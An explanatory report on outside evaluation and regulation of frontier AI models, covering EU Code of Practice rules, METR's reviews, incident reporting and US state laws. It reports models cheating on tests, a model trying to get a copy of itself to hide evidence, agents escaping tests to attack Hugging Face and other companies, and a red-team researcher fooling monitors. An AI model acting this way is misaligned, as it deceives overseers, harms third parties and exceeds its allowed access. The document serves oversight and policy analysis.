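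The other exception applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider may then go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and if the provider has no control over its conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect this independence. To be qualified, the evaluator also needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security. It must agree to protect any confidential information it needs.

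Evaluators should get the resources that the provider's own testers need. Depending on the test, these may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, a version with as few safeguards as possible, relevant training data and past results. Evaluators also need enough computing power to repeat long runs. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, but that time has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing them. If a team with 20 days spends two weeks getting an unfamiliar scaffold to work, it has only two weeks left for everything else. The provider may not store or analyse test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' permission, so it can't use them to train the model to pass.

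After release, providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

These evaluators also get protection from legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

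### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

The Code requires outside testing of models, but not outside review of the whole case for release. Anthropic's policy requires that review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are serious enough to count toward requiring outside review. The threshold condition is the weaker part of the rule, because it makes review compulsory only after the company has decided that a model has crossed the threshold, and review is most valuable while that is still unclear. The public learned of METR's doubts about the July models from a review that Anthropic's policy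 did not require.

The Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a public or private review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

Reviewing organisations, their individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The policy also warns against using teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

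Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report, so a critical review may arrive too late to influence the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not yet made this a rule.

Under its policy, Anthropic may withhold material from outside reviewers only for legal reasons. The reviewers judge whether the redactions in the public report are justified, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether the redacted material matters to any of their disagreements. To do this, they need both the public report and a version without those redactions, as METR had for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Except for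 confidential information, reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release and published its findings on 26 June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also gave METR a guide to setting up its coding agent and updated answers to a questionnaire about its practices.

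METR could not settle on a time horizon, its main measurement, because the model cheated so often. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, makes the stronger claim that the model was also below the lower High threshold. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

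METR concentrated on capability, but it also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, and had avoided training the model's written reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these problems, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

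Events the following month showed that catching some obvious misbehaviour was not good evidence that OpenAI would catch a serious attack in time. OpenAI was slow to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the agents had discussed what they were doing quite openly. METR had itself warned that a test before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

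A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research

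METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report took much longer: nine weeks from start to publication, about twice the 30 days in Anthropic's policy. It began on 6 March, when a small team received non-public material and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, and published them on 8 May.

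METR saw an internal critique of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, and the questions from the staff survey, which was the main evidence for the case. It also had five passages missing from the public sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions, both from an earlier review.

This access exposed flaws in Anthropic's staff survey that no test of the model could have found. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at zero. Anthropic also told staff on the form that their answers would help rule a higher level of safeguards in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities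 "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with the five people whose first answers suggested more risk.

METR agreed with four of the five main claims it picked out. It was uncertain about the other, that ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low. METR would probably have rejected the overall conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It also relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of science.

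In its review, METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking direct signs of progress, such as algorithmic efficiency. The second version of the review left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR's review had considerable limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep its supporting evidence private. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Anthropic's strongest model when it appeared, Claude Mythos Preview.

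METR returned to the subject in the autumn with far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also had both the public and private versions of the August report, which allowed it to criticise the public wording about the speed-up. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

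### METR's risk report on four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026 and covering February and March, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used them. It organised the evidence around what agents could do, whether they might try to cause harm, and whether anyone would stop them.

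METR's main finding was that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not sustain one against a determined response. This depended partly on the companies' defences. To test these, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for them to beat.

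That conclusion relies on the written reasoning being honest. METR had details of the models' architecture, which are strong evidence that the models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also had statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. These statements are weaker evidence, because they don't rule out accidents like the ones Anthropic later found in its own training.

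METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The findings apply only to four companies that agreed to take part, at one point in time. METR expected the risk to grow within months, so the reassuring part of its conclusion was likely to become outdated soon after publication.

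### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models by agreement with companies. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, including its ability to develop software and AI. The UK institute has since done some of the most direct work on autonomy, with its RepliBench tests of self-replication and its simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned exercise. The US center's work on hijacked agents showed that using stronger attacks can change test results substantially.

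Government testers don't need an AI company's money, and they may know about secret attack methods that a private group could never see. The UK institute published findings about Astra that were unflattering to OpenAI. But a government may want access to models for its own purposes, or face pressure to help its national companies. Readers should check who decides what an institute may publish, as they would for a private evaluator.

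Government testing can also delay products. When OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview, it accepted a US government access process as a short-term step but opposed making it the default, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. This is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against what testers might find before millions of people have the model.

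Every additional tester's environment is another place from which a model could escape, as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July showed. Under the Code, providers should consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access. These risks justify strict conditions for isolation and monitoring, but they are a poor reason to refuse access, since OpenAI's own test environment failed as well.

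### How independent is outside evaluation?

Most of this work still depends on companies choosing to cooperate. A company can decline an assessment, offer a weaker version of the model or look for a friendlier evaluator next time. The Code reduces this freedom by committing providers to outside tests, but they still pick the evaluator and only have to explain their choice to the AI Office.

A company's right to veto publication can distort the public record even if it is seldom used. Suppose reviewers reach critical conclusions in three of ten reviews and companies block two of the three. Readers would see one critical review out of eight and think that 12.5% of cases had serious problems, rather than 30%. There is no sign that this happened to METR, and Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared.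 Evaluators should insist on at least the right to disclose that a review is under way.

The terms of outside review seem to be improving. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They expected different terms in future, after Anthropic made an announcement about independent evaluators. For the assessment of research speed that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

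Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, since spreading them could increase the risk under review, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold evidence of a monitoring failure. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgement. They still can't check that judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

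Short deadlines are easier to deal with. A tester with only a few days before a launch will probably underestimate a capable model, because good elicitation takes time. One remedy, which METR favours, is to assess whole companies regularly. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Assessors can study all of these without waiting for a launch. The drawback is delay, as when METR's judgement on Anthropic's July models appeared in November, four days before the company released Mythos 5.2, so a short test of each major model is still worth doing alongside the slower assessments.

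The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to fix. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its website, it also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. According to METR (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR also helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum. If METR overlooks a risk, several companies and a regulator may overlook it too. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it could not do them without access from the companies.

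Common standards may help newer groups to compete, and a provider can split the work, with one team testing the model's hacking ability, another reviewing the argument and a third auditing procedures. These measures will not quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators. Until there are more, the Code's exception for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator will be important. The AI Office should ask any provider that relies on it when the search began, whom the provider approached and what access it offered, because a qualified team may well decline if it is offered only a week with a heavily filtered model.

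## How regulators review the assessments

A provider can put a general-purpose model on sale in the EU without approval from any European authority. It assesses the model, sends its documents to the AI Office and decides whether to launch. The Office can then ask questions, test the model, demand changes and, in the end, prepare a fine. It has had all these powers only since 2 August 2026.

### From notification to a fine

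A provider usually first contacts the Commission during training, to notify it that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations. A signatory of the Code must then confirm its framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. If a provider notifies the Commission on 15 March and launches on 1 October, the Office should have the framework by late April, but it may not learn how the provider applied it to this model until it receives the Model Report on launch day, five months later.

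The Act then gives the Commission four powers, which it exercises through the Office.

| Article | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, through the provider's service or with deeper access, including source code | The information received is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk; it consults the member states' AI Board first and may appoint outside experts |
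| 93 | Request compliance measures or new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | New safeguards require an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or through negligence, gave false or incomplete information, refused access or ignored a requested measure |

The Office can demand new safeguards only after testing the model itself or having experts test it, even if it already finds the Model Report unconvincing. Oddly, Article 93 doesn't require testing before a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". If the Office recalled a model without test results to support the decision, the provider would almost certainly go to court.

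Many cases should end before the Office requests measures, because it can first open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

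A Scientific Panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the Office to a systemic risk. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026.

### What a signature proves

A provider that signs the Code promises to follow a method, but its signature is not evidence that it ran the tests properly or that the model is safe. Article 55 lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Only compliance with such a standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, so Martino Lena (2026), like others, overstates the Code's legal effect in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* by describing it as creating a presumption of compliance.

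Signing the Code still has practical advantages. Under its guidelines, the Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that hasn't signed might show that it complies by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions.

Meta is the best-known company in that position. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only part of the Code but is still committed to most of what this assessment involves. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, although the Act covers any that offers a model in the EU.

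### Who is responsible inside the company

A regulator also needs to know who at the provider made each decision. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities and describe them in their frameworks. The Code suggests who might hold each one:

- **Risk oversight:** a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership:** the executives who run the risky activity, such as the head of research.
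- **Support and monitoring:** a chief risk officer or similar, who does not also make the decisions about developing the model.
- **Assurance:** internal audit or an outside body, which checks that the other three are doing their jobs.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this commitment. The analysis concentrates on the division of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and derives priorities and a detailed checklist. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power to work independently, so that a chief risk officer, for example, doesn't have to ask the head of research for computing time to repeat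 a test.

Commitment 8 also requires a healthy risk culture, which is harder to check from documents. A reviewer can learn more by examining a specific event. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the Office could ask who had the authority to stop the hacking test after the June alert, whether that person received the alert, and who could have overruled the advice to continue.

### The first requests for information

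The AI Office began by asking questions in letters dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the title misleading.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked AI developers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, including through physical security. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with their recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some providers did not get these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and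 then fine it.

On two of these topics, a Model Report can make a provider's practice sound better than it is. For example, a provider can truthfully report that it hired an outside evaluator without mentioning that it ignored the evaluator's main recommendation.

The Office has since made more specific demands. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the Commission's demand on 9 October (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). That day Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, whose members then contributed their own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every instance in which a model breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and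 explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

A request for "every instance" is demanding because an honest answer may require a company to search logs it has never examined for this purpose. Anthropic found its own three break-ins only by going back through old records. The Office may also learn from the answer which logs don't exist.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted information about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If these claims are true, they weaken any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

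The only steps the Commission has publicly described are requests for information. In a November open letter, The Future Society, other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, starting with evaluations and moving to fines and removal from the market if necessary. Three months is a short time for a new regulator facing its first serious cases, but models change so quickly that a year-long inquiry could end with findings about a model nobody uses any more.

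The Office now also takes complaints from the public and from firms that build on providers' models, as well as confidential reports from whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source on containment failures, because outsiders often can't tell that one has happened.

### How the EU reacted to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack less than two weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

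The Commission's first public response, on 31 July, was a mild call from senior officials for developers to have tools that monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). By 11 September its tone had changed, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

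A recall would have been an awkward remedy here because the research model behind most of the attack was never on sale, and OpenAI had stopped using it on 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can shut down one model and carry on with another, so it is more useful to ask what would prevent the next incident. He raised the possibility of restricting a model's internet access, which this attack depended on, until the provider has dealt with the safety problem.

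Another case emerged on 18 September, when Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. The Commission maintained that month that it already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, planned to bring the leading companies together to discuss the pace of development.

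### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
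| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. One likely reason is that a cyberattack can still be spreading, so an early report lets the regulator warn other targets, while it may take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death. Until an incident is resolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

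If a model escapes from a test and seriously breaches another company's systems, the five-day period applies. The provider has two days if that company runs a power grid and the intrusion causes serious, irreversible disruption.

When the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI concluded between 19 and 21 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day period would have ended between 24 and 26 July. If the period had started with the break-in on 10 July, it would have ended on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A company that is slow to notice incidents therefore gets more time. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents, but it can't set a deadline for something the company doesn't know about.

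It is less clear than the table suggests that the law required a report. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which are not on that list, but the Code is voluntary. To show that the Act required a report, someone would have to argue that access to 41 servers and the copying of four private code repositories amounted to serious harm to property, or that the data theft met another part of the definition.

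Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the July case was reportable under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report.

OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident, in which its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares treats reporting it as a legal requirement. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more cautious, because the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Commission confirmed that the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

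A provider that is unsure whether to report an incident should report it, because the regulator cannot see that several small escapes share a cause if reports are missing. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. The Commission could help by publishing a few worked examples of incidents that do and do not need to be reported.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

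The dispute about reporting is part of a larger one over whether the Act applies to models before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and attacks a live company fits that definition poorly, even though it is acting in the real world.

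The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market, and finds it hard to say how the Office's powers apply to a model that never reached the market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is true only if the Commission's broad view is right.

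The broad view fits the risk much better, since a model capable of escaping can do so before anyone sells it. But it depends on a loose reading of the text, and a court might not accept it for a model that a company never intended to release.

The Commission has an easier argument in the July case because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July, the day before the break-in began. If Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI could hardly say it was still in pre-market development. A future escape may involve only a research model, and the Commission would then have to rely on the disputed reading.

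Signatories to the Code voluntarily promise to assess risk throughout development, but that promise can't expand the Commission's power to impose fines. A signatory that broke a promise not backed by a legal duty might lose little more than the benefits of signing.

### Rules in the United States

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, and the federal government has a voluntary arrangement. The main duties in both states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold.

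| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to apply from January 2027 | Voluntary, under an executive order of June 2026 |
| What developers must assess | Four named risks and any other systemic risk they identify | Catastrophic risks from weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, and loss of control | Largely as in California | No public list |
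| Who reads it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries on internal use | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal government |
| Does internal use count? | For signatories, yes; the Act's reach is disputed | Yes | Yes | The order concerns access before release |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | None published |
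| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing such risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

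California's rules on internal use are clearer than the EU's. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, even if the model hasn't been released.

California is much less able than the EU to check the assessments it receives. The state can sue a developer for breaking the law or the developer's own framework, but SB 53, unlike Article 92, gives no agency the power to obtain a model and test it. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is roughly a thousandth of the EU's.

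An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable in California either. The law's category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and that attack caused neither. Another category covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue for or against applying this category, because OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test that wasn't designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, and they were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

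New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. New York's law differs mainly in its new supervisory office and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers that operate in both states will mostly need one framework and two reporting procedures. Federal action could still displace both laws, since the White House has pressed for a single national standard and instructed the Justice Department to challenge state rules it considers burdensome.

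The federal framework offers the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order that created it disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market, which showed companies what might happen if they refused to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, calls the result a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reported that in early November officials were declining to explain how the framework works. Developers therefore can't tell which results would delay their models, and outsiders don't know whether the government looked at autonomy at all.

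The US federal government sees models earliest but publishes the least about what it finds. The EU asks for the fullest documents but may receive the test results after launch, while California gives the public the most information.

South Korea also has binding rules under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The act requires developers of the largest systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

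### Providers set their own criteria

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little control over. Providers decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and these choices often look like technical details.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. If the threshold is 50%, whether the model has crossed it depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it, but nothing required it to explain that this was a choice.

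Her other examples are harder to defend on technical grounds. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to accepting outside evaluators on its premises.

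A common objection to fixed standards is that they would soon be out of date. If a regulator had written a list of required tests in 2024, models would now get perfect scores on them. Martino Lena accepts this and proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which providers have to make judgements, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. The Office could then see, for example, that four companies count refusals one way and a fifth counts them the other way.

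This is a good idea and would take fairly little effort, though a company could describe a poor choice clearly and still make it. The Office would also need to know that the description was true, and the November open letter asks for the EU to have the capacity to check providers' declarations about computing power and test results.

### Rules for models, risks from systems

The Code covers only models, so a regulator could find nothing wrong with a Model Report even if a wholesaler using the model allows its agent to withdraw all the money in the company's bank account.

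Signatories must anticipate foreseeable scaffolds, but they can't set a customer's permissions. The Act's separate rules for AI systems offer limited help at present. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and an agent that pays invoices may not count as high-risk. National authorities are to enforce most of the rules for systems, but by March 2026 only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, according to 高.

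For at least another year, the model's provider will often be the only company in the chain whose assessment anyone reviews. This makes what the provider tells its customers about failure rates and safe permissions more important, and the Office could reasonably ask to see this information. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, considered agents as a possible subject for future work.

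### Too few staff

Stan reported that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Benifei thinks the Office has adequate legal powers but needs more political support, money and expertise to use them.

METR's autumn review of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, which gives a rough sense of scale. If half of the 36 people could do such work for 44 weeks a year, they would have 18 × 44 = 792 weeks, enough for about 29 reviews. Each provider has four compulsory risks, so they could review each risk thoroughly once a year at seven providers. That would leave almost no time for a second model from any of those providers, or for an emergency.

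The unit seems large enough to supervise companies but far too small to repeat the assessment of every model. It should therefore choose a few claims that a provider's case depends on and test them rigorously. The Commission can also appoint independent experts and has named a lead scientific adviser. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams would see incidents much sooner, but they might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they were monitoring.

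### Too much paperwork

Companies complain that the rules require too much. The cost of the reports, tests and records is hardest to bear for a small developer whose model is just over the threshold, because a large developer can spread it over many products.

The Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, and few of them train models with 10²⁵ operations. The largest providers were already writing frameworks and system cards before the law required them. For a company that spends billions on training, the documents are a minor expense. Delay and scrutiny probably matter more to it, because a Model Report shows its reasoning to regulators, who can challenge it.

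Duplicate reporting is a fairer complaint. Once New York's law applies, a developer whose agent escapes could have to report it there within 72 hours, in the EU within five days and in California within 15 days, and each defines a reportable incident differently. Preparing these reports could take time from the engineers who understand the incident and should be containing it. The regulators could agree on a common form for the first report without giving up any of their separate powers.
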